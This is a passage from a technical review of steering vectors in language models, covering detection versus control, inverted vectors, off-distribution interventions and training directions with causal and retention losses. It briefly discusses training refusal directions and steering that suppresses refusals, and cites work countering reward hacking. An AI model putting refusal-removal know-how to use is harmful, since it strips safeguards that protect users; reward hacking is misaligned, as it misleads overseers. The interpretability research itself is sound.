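Both reductions are statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p < 0.0001). The comparison with a random direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions and a random direction typically captures only about 1/√8192 of an activation's length, or 0.13 out of 12.1. Ablating the random direction still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, but a fairer control would have disturbed the output as much as ablating the fitted direction did.

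The mean differences from the two halves were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. The ridge-regularised directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, although they separated the held-out prompts about as well as the mean differences did (AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91, against 0.89 and 0.96). The ridge estimate therefore depended much more on which examples were used to compute it.

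#### What the surviving cases show

Ablation removed 14 of the 21 clarifying questions in the first half, but two other responses became clarifying questions, leaving nine. In the second half, it removed 18 of 23. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most but not all of the behaviour.

The clarifying questions that remain after ablation may depend on a second direction or on something nonlinear. They could also result from an imprecise estimate of the first direction. The estimates from the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.82. If their errors are independent, each estimate has a cosine similarity of √0.82, or about 0.91, with the direction they share. Ablating one estimate then leaves 18% of the shared direction's squared length, which might be enough to produce a few clarifying questions. Estimating the direction from several hundred prompts would help distinguish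 these explanations, because questions caused by estimation error should become rarer.

The experiment also did not test whether the effect of ablation is specific. Every test prompt came from the same category, so the results do not show whether ablation would stop the model from asking for clarification when a request is genuinely unclear.

### Directions that detect but do not control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The mean difference between the two sets also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often and make up more answers.

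A second detector used the model's output vectors, which turn an activation into a score for each word. It was the average vector for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model did not wrongly decline any questions about real things. The direction therefore partly controlled the behaviour.

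The study's best-known figure is the cosine similarity of 0.12 between this second detector and an "intervention direction" for declining to answer, built in the same way from words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models from three families. These low values are weaker evidence of a gap between detection and control than they appear, because the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the output vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11. The failure of the mean difference is better evidence because it involved no word lists.

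Galeone and colleagues suggest that the tendency to copy names outweighs the detection signal. At layer 25, converting the activation directly into next-token scores gave "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", a probability of about 99%, and removing the detector's component hardly changed that probability. The explanation is incomplete, because copying dominated even more for real names, which caused no problem.

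They also tried rotating the second detector by 15 degrees towards the intervention direction. On 60 harder questions about invented things, the model declined 73% of the more obvious ones, up from 40%, and 60% of the subtler ones, up from 13%. It wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things. The rotation may have contributed little, though, because in an earlier test on 20 invented names, the model declined 17 with the original detector and 18 with the rotated one.

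One behaviour did not show the gap between detection and control. Gemma-2-2B wraps JSON, a data format, in the marks that set off computer code. Subtracting the output vector for those marks from the one for an opening brace gives a single direction that both detected the wrapping and removed it on every test query. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so. Even here, a mean difference between wrapped and unwrapped outputs was almost at right angles to the direction that worked.

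Similarly, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a model's medical errors could be read from its activations, but a fixed steering vector did not correct them.

#### Vectors that push the wrong way

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied mean differences in the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They tested five concepts, including truthfulness and a preference for short-term rewards, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some vectors scored examples with the concept higher than examples without it, yet adding them reliably reduced the concept in the output. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it reduced wealth-seeking at every usable strength.

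They collected 45 inverted vectors and 45 regular ones for comparison, three of each for every combination of model and concept. Because they picked the strongest cases, these counts do not measure how common inversion is.

A simple example shows how inversion can arise. Suppose later layers compute 2a − b from the outputs of two heads, and both a and b are 1 higher on average for true statements. The result is then also 1 higher on average for true statements. But although b on its own is a good detector of truth, increasing it lowers the result. Adding the full mean difference, (1, 1), still raises the result by 1, as the worst-case theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not cover adding only one head's share of that difference.

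Torop and colleagues found that, before the model generated any text, regular vectors raised the concept's score in later heads that detect it, while inverted vectors lowered it. The average of these responses, which they call the spoof score, distinguished the two kinds of vector with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 82% of the vectors correctly. They treat the score as a symptom of inversion rather than its cause.

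They then applied the score to a 2023 method that steers the heads with the best detectors. Reversing the vectors with negative scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. In Qwen, though, the original method raised the truthfulness score from 0.83 to 0.91, while the version with reversed vectors raised it only to 0.86.

#### Three conditions for an effect

Shafran and Geva offer a more general account that covers weak and reversed effects. They measure a concept by the total probability P of the words that express it. For a small push v, the change in P is approximately

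σ(Jv) · σ(c) · corr(c, Jv)

Here Jv is the change the push causes in each word's score, and c is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first factor, capacity, is the sensitivity discussed above. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words, and it can be negative.

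The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability of "Yes". It is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%. A truth direction can therefore seem useless if the prompt makes "Yes" an unlikely continuation, whatever the model represents.

An experiment tested this on 16,000 web texts and 50 concepts by comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of a mean-difference vector by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The formula guarantees this pattern for tiny pushes, and the experiment shows that the pattern also holds for pushes of a practical size.

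Alignment depends on the context as well as the direction. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed along a direction for green. The output was most sensitive at the final word, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the final word.

They also used capacity to repair probes. Training probes only within the 128 directions that most affected the output improved their median steering score by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. The gains in the other two models were smaller than Gemma's. The probes' median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The repaired probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which needs no repair.

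### Predicting where steering will work

Besides the agreement between pair differences that Robertson and colleagues used, researchers have looked for other quick ways to predict whether steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the accuracy of the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into next-token scores. Accuracy here is how often the correct word scores highest. In five models, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect.

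Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others. The 24 concepts also shared a uniform format. In a first attempt with more varied tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant.

The logit lens also picked the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of five tasks in Gemma-2-2B. For the fifth, geography, steering at the layer it picked had 0.1% of the best layer's effect. A trained probe would not have helped choose a layer, because it was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

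In one of Billa's exceptions, a task on odd and even numbers, the logit lens was right 27% of the time, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003 because the vector did not favour the word "odd". In another, on gender, steering added only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, which left little room for an increase. That is hard to accept, since by Shafran and Geva's formula a push should have most effect at a probability close to 40%.

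A low score does not rule out steering either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Some worked even though the logit lens could not recover the answer from the activations. In five of ten such cases, a small neural network also failed to recover it.

Another possible predictor of steering success is how well the mean difference separates the two classes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that, across 36 datasets, better separation went with larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The two results may be compatible, because the first study divided the distance between the classes by their spread, while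 the second used the distance alone.

Galeone and colleagues concluded that the cosine similarity between a detector and the intervention direction does not predict steerability. When they computed the detector from activations, the similarity was close to zero for both JSON formatting and invented answers, although only the formatting was easy to control. Of these predictors, the logit lens has worked best, but only for single-word answers. For "Yes" and "No" answers, it can narrow down the layers to test, but the steering test is still needed to determine which of them work.

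### Whether the effect reflects damage

A serious objection to all these tests is that an intervention may push activations to values that no ordinary input would produce, so the change in output may show how the network malfunctions rather than how it normally works. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* cites a 2026 proof that steering moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce.

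Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, confirmed that the problem is common. They compared natural activations with those produced by three popular methods, including adding a mean difference, and found that all three moved activations away from the natural distribution. Some of this divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. Divergence is a problem when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't. That pathway could produce the expected "Yes" and seem to confirm the hypothesis, or cause changes that appear only on inputs the researcher did not test.

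Using small strengths partly addresses the concern that the added vector damages the model's processing. Adding Δμ to a false statement's activation usually keeps its component along Δμ within the range of real statements, which the researcher can check directly. If adding half of Δμ shifts the log-odds half as much as adding all of it, damage is a less likely explanation than if the effect appears suddenly at ten times Δμ. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, a vector a quarter as long as the activation reduced clarifying questions from 40% to 16%, so the result does not depend on the extreme settings.

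A fixed limit on side effects, like Sadeghi and Becker's, guards against general damage to the model. If steering along a direction changes the answers while side effects stay within a small limit, widespread disruption is unlikely, but a hidden pathway could still activate only on the statements being steered.

The researcher can also swap in values from real inputs, for instance by replacing a false statement's component along r with the component from a true one. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. Grant and colleagues give the example of natural activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. Swapping the entire activation, as Marks and Tegmark did to find where the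 model represents truth, avoids this problem at that layer and token. But it also transfers everything else the activation encodes about the other statement, so it cannot isolate the effect of one direction.

For concepts with more than two values, the path between values also matters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama-3.1-8B between days of the week. When they steered along a straight line between two days, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. When they steered along a curve fitted through the average activation for each day, probability moved through the days in order. The curve's intermediate points may not be natural either, since *Spokes, not a Ring* found no meaningful states between the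 days in the same model. Truth has only two values in these datasets, so the ends of the path matter more than its middle.

The most direct way to test whether an effect depends on activations diverging from natural ones is to reduce the divergence and see whether the effect remains. Grant and colleagues did this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using an intervention trained by gradient descent. They added a penalty for divergence, which reduced it without making the intervention less accurate, so in that case the effect did not depend on the extra divergence.

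## Refining a direction by gradient descent with causal and retention losses

The mean difference Δμ is computed from activations alone. Im and Li prove that, for matched pairs of activations h₁ and h₀, Δμ is the vector v that minimizes the average squared distance between h₀ + v and h₁. This objective doesn't include what the model outputs, so a researcher has to add Δμ and check whether the outputs change. With gradient descent, the researcher can instead choose a change in output and train a vector to produce it.

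Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained refusal directions this way, and Yu and colleagues adapted the procedure to the truth of simple statements. Both teams froze the model's weights and trained only the direction r, which has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B.

### The three losses

A truth direction should change the model's "Yes" or "No" answer when added, change it when ablated, and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Each requirement becomes a loss, a number that falls as r gets better at meeting it:

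- The addition loss L_add is the average of −ln P("Yes") over false statements, with α·r added to the activations.
- The ablation loss L_abl is the average of −ln P("No") over true statements, with r ablated.
- The retention loss L_ret is the average KL divergence between the unedited and the edited model on unrelated instructions.

Yu and colleagues compute the two causal losses from probabilities normalized over only "Yes" and "No", so each loss depends only on the difference between the two words' scores. This simplifies training but hides some kinds of damage. For example, the addition loss would be low if "Yes" scored well above "No", even if the edited model gave 95% of its probability over the full vocabulary to an unrelated word.

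The retention loss uses Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as requests to rewrite a sentence. The unedited model writes a 30-token answer. The edited model then processes the same answer, and the loss compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position. The edited model never writes its own text, but the divergence weights each token by the unedited model's probability. The sum over positions therefore still estimates how much the two models' distributions over whole answers differ, provided the answers are random samples from the unedited model.

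An edit can visibly damage a model's output even when the average divergence is low. Suppose the edit moves 5% of the probability at every position onto a nonsense word. The divergence is about 0.05 nats per token, half the limit of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues set for an acceptable direction. But if the edited model generated 30-token answers, nearly four in five would contain the nonsense word.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three:

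L = λ_add·L_add + λ_abl·L_abl + λ_ret·L_ret

Wollschläger and colleagues set the weights to 0.2 for addition, 1 for ablation and 1 for retention. Suppose that adding r gives "Yes" a probability of 90% on false statements, ablating r gives "No" a probability of 20% on true statements, and the retention divergence is 0.04. Then L = 0.2·0.11 + 1.61 + 0.04 = 1.67. Almost all of this loss comes from the ablation term, so r has the most room to improve there.

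The addition and ablation losses are both needed because they test different things. With only the addition loss, training can find a vector that pushes the answer towards "Yes" through a pathway that ordinary statements never use. Ablating such a vector does little, because ordinary activations have almost no component along it, and only the ablation loss detects this. The ablation loss on its own doesn't test whether adding the vector has any effect on false statements.

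Wollschläger and colleagues varied the balance between the two causal losses when training a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B. Both kinds of intervention succeeded more than 80% of the time when the addition loss had 20% to 80% of the combined weight. With the addition loss alone, ablating the trained direction worked only 20% of the time. The exact balance therefore matters little as long as both losses are present.

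### The training loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a random vector r of length 1.
2. Draw a batch of false statements, true statements and unrelated instructions.
3. Run the model with r added on the false statements, and with r ablated on the true statements and the instructions. Compute L.
4. Compute the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which L changes with each entry of r, and replace r with r − η∇L, where η is a small step size.
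5. Divide r by its length, and repeat from step 2 until L stops falling.

In two dimensions, if r = (1, 0), ∇L = (2, −1) and η = 0.1, the gradient step gives (0.8, 0.1). Dividing by its length of 0.81 gives (0.99, 0.12), so the direction has turned by about 7 degrees. Rescaling keeps the added vector's length at α, so training cannot lower the addition loss by making the vector longer.

The gradient in step 4 comes from backpropagation, which computes derivatives through a network from its output backwards. For the addition loss, the gradient passes through every layer after the one where r is added. Ablation uses r at every layer and token, so the gradient of the ablation loss sums r's effects at all of them. Gradient descent can therefore adjust r to make use of nonlinear behaviour in later layers, which the calculation of Δμ leaves out.

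Wollschläger and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each entry of the vector. Their training set had 1,184 prompts of each kind, in batches of 16, and training converged before one full pass through the data, so it took fewer than 74 steps. They then ran a separate selection test on the vectors from the last 20 steps and kept the best one. The data used for that selection cannot also be used for the final test.

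#### Where the mean difference still enters

"Refinement" is a loose word for the original procedure, which starts r at random instead of adjusting Δμ. Wollschläger and colleagues still use Δμ to choose two settings. They train r at the layer that gave the best mean difference and set α to the length of Δμ. This makes the comparison between r and Δμ fairer, since both vectors act at the same place with the same length. But it may put r at a disadvantage if another layer would suit it better. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by searching over all layers.

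A researcher can also start from r = Δμ/|Δμ|, so that training refines an existing direction. The angle between the starting and final vectors measures how far training moved it. L can have several separate minima, so training from this start may settle into a nearby one and miss a better direction elsewhere. Running both kinds of start takes little compute when each needs under a hundred steps.

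The addition loss also measures a vector's effect at only one strength, α, although Wollschläger and colleagues define a good direction as one whose effect grows steadily with strength. A vector could flip every answer at that α and behave erratically at half of it. Drawing α at random from a range during training would address this.

### What retention does to the direction

The retention loss penalizes some directions more than others. An edit δ to one activation changes the score of every possible next token. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that for small edits, the KL divergence is about half the variance of these score changes, with each token weighted by its current probability.

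Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, and the edit raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. The variance is 0.9·0.1·0.5² = 0.0225, so the formula gives 0.011 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.010. If the two words start at 50% each, the same edit produces a divergence of 0.031 nats. If the edit raises both scores by 0.5, the variance and the divergence are both zero, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities.

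Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry this result back from the output to a middle layer. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the final activation for a small change at the middle layer, let W contain the tokens' output vectors as rows, and let p be the vector of next-token probabilities. Then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = JᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)WJ

F is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to the activation. For a push of length a along a unit vector r, the formula becomes ½a²·rᵀFr, which is Shafran and Geva's ½(a·s)² with s² = rᵀFr. F therefore gives the sensitivity of every direction. For the retention loss, F is averaged over positions in unrelated text.

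#### The cheapest direction for a given effect

Let g be the gradient of the wanted quantity, such as the log-odds of "Yes" on false statements, so that a small edit δ changes it by g·δ. If side effects did not matter, the most effective push of a given length would point along g. To find the edit that achieves an effect of 1 with the least divergence on unrelated text, minimise ½δᵀFδ while holding g·δ at 1. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, Fδ, must be a multiple of g. When F has an inverse, this gives

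δ = F⁻¹g / (gᵀF⁻¹g)

and a cost of 1/(2gᵀF⁻¹g). Take g = (1, 1) and F = [[9, 0], [0, 1]], so that unrelated text is three times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second.

| Direction | Edit with an effect of 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Along g | (0.5, 0.5) | ½(9·0.25 + 0.25) = 1.25 nats |
| Along F⁻¹g | (0.1, 0.9) | ½(9·0.01 + 0.81) = 0.45 nats |

Both edits change the wanted quantity equally. The one that causes less collateral change is longer (0.91 against 0.71) and relies mostly on the second coordinate, where a unit of movement causes little collateral change. A shorter edit therefore doesn't necessarily cause less collateral change. The numbers are too large for the small-edit approximation to be accurate, but dividing the effect by ten divides the collateral change from each edit by a hundred, so the ratio between them stays the same.

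F⁻¹g is called the natural gradient in optimisation theory. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives the general result that it produces the largest change in an objective for a given KL divergence.

The formula resembles the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, because both maximise a linear quantity while holding a quadratic one fixed. The discriminant maximises the gap between the class averages for a given scatter within each class, while F⁻¹g maximises the wanted change in output for a given amount of unwanted change. Σ describes how activations vary between inputs and F describes how outputs respond to activations, so neither matrix can replace the other.

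Σ⁻¹ turns a displacement, Δμ, into probe weights, while F⁻¹ turns g, which behaves like probe weights, into a displacement.

#### How unequal the costs are

If F were a multiple of the identity matrix, g and F⁻¹g would point the same way, so the correction would have no effect. Wang and colleagues computed F exactly in GPT-2 Small and found it extremely uneven, with most of the sensitivity in the equivalent of 2–17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer.

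They then steered towards verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", once with F and once with the identity matrix in its place. For the same change in verb form, leaving out F increased the divergence on other words by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small and, at early and middle layers, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant. Yu and colleagues' truth directions worked best near that depth, so the correction could matter less for truth than these figures suggest. The method also computes a new direction for each text, while a truth direction has to work for all statements.

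The quadratic approximation holds only for small edits, and Entesari and colleagues prove that the true divergence can be larger or smaller than it predicts. They use the approximation as a training penalty, which avoids estimating how an edit changes all the text that follows. Wollschläger and colleagues compute the actual divergence at each step, so their training does not depend on the approximation. F is useful there only for explaining which directions the retention loss favours.

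### The cost of ablating a direction

In Wollschläger and colleagues' version, the edit in the retention loss is ablation. The change to an activation is then δ = −(r·h)r, and the approximation becomes

KL ≈ ½(r·h)²·rᵀFr

The retention loss has two factors, the squared component of unrelated activations along r and the output's sensitivity to changes along r. Training can reduce the loss by finding a direction along which unrelated activations have little component, or one along which changes barely affect the output on unrelated text.

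Suppose two directions have the same sensitivity, rᵀFr = 0.02. Along the first, activations on unrelated text have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their mean squared component is 1 and ablation gives a retention loss of about 0.01 nats. Along the second, they have mean 3 and the same standard deviation, so the mean squared component is 3² + 1² = 10 and the loss is about 0.10 nats. The second loss is larger because ablation sets the component to zero, which removes the mean of 3 as well as the variation around it. Minimizing the retention loss therefore turns r away from the mean activation on unrelated text. Taking the difference between the two class means, Δμ, does not guarantee this, because Δμ may lie partly along a component shared by nearly all text.

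Real training ablates r at every layer, so the effects accumulate and the one-layer formula gives only the general tendency. But the formula explains why weighting retention too heavily is harmful. As λ_ret grows, the best unit vector approaches whichever direction least affects unrelated text, even if that direction is unrelated to truth. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this problem for refusal in Qwen2.5-3B. Raising λ_ret to 4 reduced side effects with little loss of effectiveness, but beyond 4 effectiveness dropped sharply.

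Penalising the side effects of ablating r doesn't control the side effects of adding it. If activations on unrelated text have no component along r, ablation leaves them unchanged, but addition still shifts them by α·r, as it does every activation, and can disrupt the model's output. A researcher who plans to add r should therefore include a second KL term that measures the side effects of addition.

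The weights are also hard to choose in advance, because a given λ_ret does not correspond to a particular amount of damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* corrects existing steering vectors and treats side effects as a constraint instead. For a truth direction, the researcher could limit the divergence to, say, 0.05 nats, raising λ_ret whenever the divergence exceeds that limit and lowering it when the divergence is well below. *OPIUM* (2026) measures retention by comparing activations at a later layer instead of output distributions, so it also penalises internal changes that never reach the output.

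### Targets inherited from the mean difference

A cross-entropy loss needs a target text, and models phrase things differently. To get targets in each model's own style, Wollschläger and colleagues generated them by intervening on the model with the mean-difference direction. They added the direction to get 30-token examples of the behaviour and ablated it to get 30-token examples without the behaviour. They then trained r to make those texts probable.

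Any fault in the mean difference can pass into r this way. Suppose r were trained as a direction for truthful long answers, but adding Δμ also made the model's answers curt, so that every target was curt. Minimizing the loss would then push r toward causing curtness, and the retention loss would penalize this only if r also shortened answers to unrelated instructions. If r later produced the same kind of answers as Δμ, that would not be independent evidence that both directions represent the same concept.

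The method also needs a working mean-difference direction to start from. Yu and colleagues tried to extend it to toxic language but could not find a valid direction, so they had no good targets and could not train anything useful.

Training toward a reference answer can penalize valid answers that are written differently. This is mostly not a problem for simple statements, because the targets are the fixed words "Yes" and "No". For reasoning problems with checkable answers, *ChainSearch* (2026) trains an added vector to raise the probability of a correct final answer. The target is the model's own answer when that is correct and a reference answer otherwise, so the vector isn't penalized when the model writes a valid answer differently from the reference. *ChainSearch* uses no retention loss, so nothing in training discourages side effects.

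Wollschläger and colleagues note that they train all their directions on the same targets, which may prevent them from finding mechanisms that would produce the behaviour in a different form. They suggest using more varied targets, or a reward from a judge that rates what the edited model writes.

### A direction that means "say Yes"

In Yu and colleagues' prompts, "Yes" always stands for true, so a direction that makes the model say "Yes" to any question can satisfy both causal losses. Adding it to the activations for a false statement produces "Yes". Ablating it from the activations for a true statement removes the push towards "Yes", which can leave "No" as the answer. The retention loss does little to rule out such a direction, because few everyday instructions call for a yes-or-no answer. Ablation changes activations only where the direction is active, so ablating a direction that is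 active only when the model is about to answer "Yes" adds almost nothing to the retention loss.

Gradient descent may be more likely to find a vector close to the difference between the output vectors for "Yes" and "No" than a truth direction. The loss depends on the model's outputs for these two words, and such a vector changes them without any computation about facts. A truth direction changes them only if later layers convert it into an answer.

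Yu and colleagues have some evidence that the directions do not just raise the score of one English word. When they let the model use its full vocabulary, it occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. But a general direction for answering in the affirmative, in any language, would produce the same result. They also found no significant difference when the answer words were "true" and "false", but this doesn't rule out such a direction either, because "true" was still the affirmative answer.

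Mean differences can have a similar fault. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) built them from multiple-choice questions and found that, on some datasets, steering worked better when the intended option was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. The vectors evidently encoded the answer format as part of the direction.

#### Reversing the question

The reversed question introduced earlier, "Is this statement false?", separates the two kinds of direction under ablation as well as addition.

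| Question | Statement and edit | Answer without the edit | With a truth direction | With a "Yes" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement correct? | False, r added | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is this statement false? | False, r added | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is this statement correct? | True, r ablated | Yes | No | No |
| Is this statement false? | True, r ablated | No | Yes | No |

A trained direction may mix truth with a tendency to say "Yes", and we can use the log-odds to estimate how much each contributes. Let D₁ be the change in the log-odds of "Yes" for the ordinary question and D₂ the change for the reversed one. If truth contributes equal and opposite amounts to the two changes, and the tendency to say "Yes" contributes equal amounts, then the truth part is (D₁ − D₂)/2 and the "Yes" part is (D₁ + D₂)/2. With D₁ = 4 and D₂ = −1, the truth part is 2.5 and the "Yes" part is 1.5,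 whereas if we had used only the ordinary question, we would have attributed the whole change of 4 to truth.

The result depends on where the edit happens. At the last token of a prompt, in a late layer, the model may already have combined the statement with the question and computed an answer. Editing the representation of truth would then be too late to affect the reversed question correctly. A failure there shows that the direction acts on the answer at that layer, but a truth direction could still exist earlier. To look for one, the researcher can put the question after the statement and edit only the statement's tokens, whose activations cannot depend on a later question.

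Training can also include reversed questions. Suppose the unedited model correctly answers "No" to ordinary questions and "Yes" to reversed ones, with log-odds of 2 in favour of the right answer, and the addition loss has the opposite answer as its target each time. Without an edit, the loss is ln(1 + e²) = 2.13 on each. A pure "Yes" direction that adds 4 to the log-odds of "Yes" cuts the loss on ordinary questions to 0.13 but raises it to 6.00 on reversed ones, for an average of 3.06. Because the loss curve is convex, the average is lowest when the "Yes" direction adds nothing. A truth direction that adds 4 to the log-odds of "Yes" on ordinary questions and subtracts 4 on reversed ones reduces both losses to 0.13.

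The unrelated yes-or-no questions recommended earlier for measuring side effects can also go into the retention set, but the choice of questions matters. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added concept vectors to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected an injected thought. As a control, they also asked unrelated questions that it normally answered "No", and the vectors did not make it answer "Yes" to these more often.

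*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the control with Qwen and Llama models and also found no general bias towards "Yes". But the rate of "Yes" rose far more on absurd questions closer in topic to the original one. For a truth direction, questions about snakes' eyelids would therefore be too easy a control. A better control keeps the same statements and asks something else about them. The researcher should reserve some of these question types for the final test, because training on all of them would leave no independent check.

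### Other training objectives

Researchers had trained steering vectors by gradient descent through frozen models before anyone combined causal and retention losses. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) starts from a random vector and trains it until GPT-2 produces one particular sentence. The trained vector works as a code for that sentence. Training can adjust many numbers to fit this single target, so a low loss is no evidence that the vector represents a concept.

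Training on one example has the same weakness when the aim is a concept. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) builds on a method by Dunefsky and Cohan that raises the probability of desired completions and lowers that of undesired ones. It trains a single vector, rather than one per example, on 108 examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its task is scored. An example stops contributing to the gradient once its loss falls below a set level. Otherwise, training could keep lowering the loss on a few easy examples until the model's text became incoherent. The same rule would help when training a truth direction, because −ln P("Yes") keeps falling as the push gets stronger, even when "Yes" already has a probability of 99%.

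#### Preference losses

A preference loss rewards the gap between a wanted and an unwanted response. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced one such loss, BiPO, because vectors computed from activation differences did not always produce the intended behaviour. For an edit with strength a, its loss is −ln σ(aβΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), β is a constant and

Δ = ln[P_edited(wanted)/P(wanted)] − ln[P_edited(unwanted)/P(unwanted)]

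For a false statement with "Yes" as the wanted answer, Δ is the change in the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". Training also uses negative values of a, for which the loss favors the opposite change, so the vector is trained to work in both directions.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that comparing the edited model with the original during training limits how well the vector steers. Steering often aims at responses that are very unlikely under the original model, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Their method, RePS, drops the comparison and gives the wanted response more weight when its probability under the original model is low. A further loss term removes any positive component along the vector and rewards the ordinary response, much like an ablation loss.

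Wu and colleagues also draw the strength α at random during training, the remedy suggested earlier for an addition loss that tests only one value. They found that this made training and tuning much more stable. Neither BiPO nor RePS has a retention loss. BiPO compares the edited model with the original, but only on the responses it is meant to change, so it does not protect unrelated behaviour.

#### Matching the model's own behaviour

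Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, avoid imposing a preferred response. Their method, CDAS, trains r with the swap described earlier, which replaces an input's component along r with the one from a contrasting input:

h → h + (r·h′ − r·h)·r

where h′ is the activation from the other input. For truth, the model would process "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" with its component along r taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Training then brings the edited model's whole next-token distribution close to the one that the unedited model has for the Paris statement. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The same loss applies with the inputs exchanged.

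This takes the targets from the model's ordinary behaviour instead of from Δμ, but it doesn't remove the "Yes" confound. If the unedited model answers "Yes" about Paris and "No" about Rome, swapping the component along a "Yes" direction reproduces the target distribution just as well. The contrasting inputs therefore need reversed questions too.

Bao and colleagues report AxBench steering scores for several objectives, averaged over the benchmark's four combinations of model and layer. The mean difference scores 0.24 on the same scale of 0 to 2.

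| Objective | Source of the wanted output | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on wanted responses | Written examples | 0.65 |
| BiPO | Pairs of responses | 0.19 |
| RePS | Pairs of responses | 0.72 |
| CDAS, strength tuned afterwards | The model's own output on contrasting inputs | 0.69 |
| CDAS, strength of 1 | The model's own output on contrasting inputs | 0.15 |

The score for plain cross-entropy is the most surprising, because a vector trained on the same kind of loss scored 0.026 in the original AxBench comparison. Wu and colleagues added random strengths to this objective as well, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. Training details can evidently matter more than the choice between cross-entropy and a preference loss.

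CDAS's low score at a strength of 1 weakens Bao and colleagues' claim that learning the strength from natural activations avoids the need for tuning. The claim that CDAS has fewer side effects is better supported. When they used each method to suppress refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, the RePS vector lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 36 percentage points, while CDAS changed it by less than one point. AxBench doesn't measure this kind of damage because it rates only the responses that steering is meant to change.

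## What refinement changes compared with the mean difference

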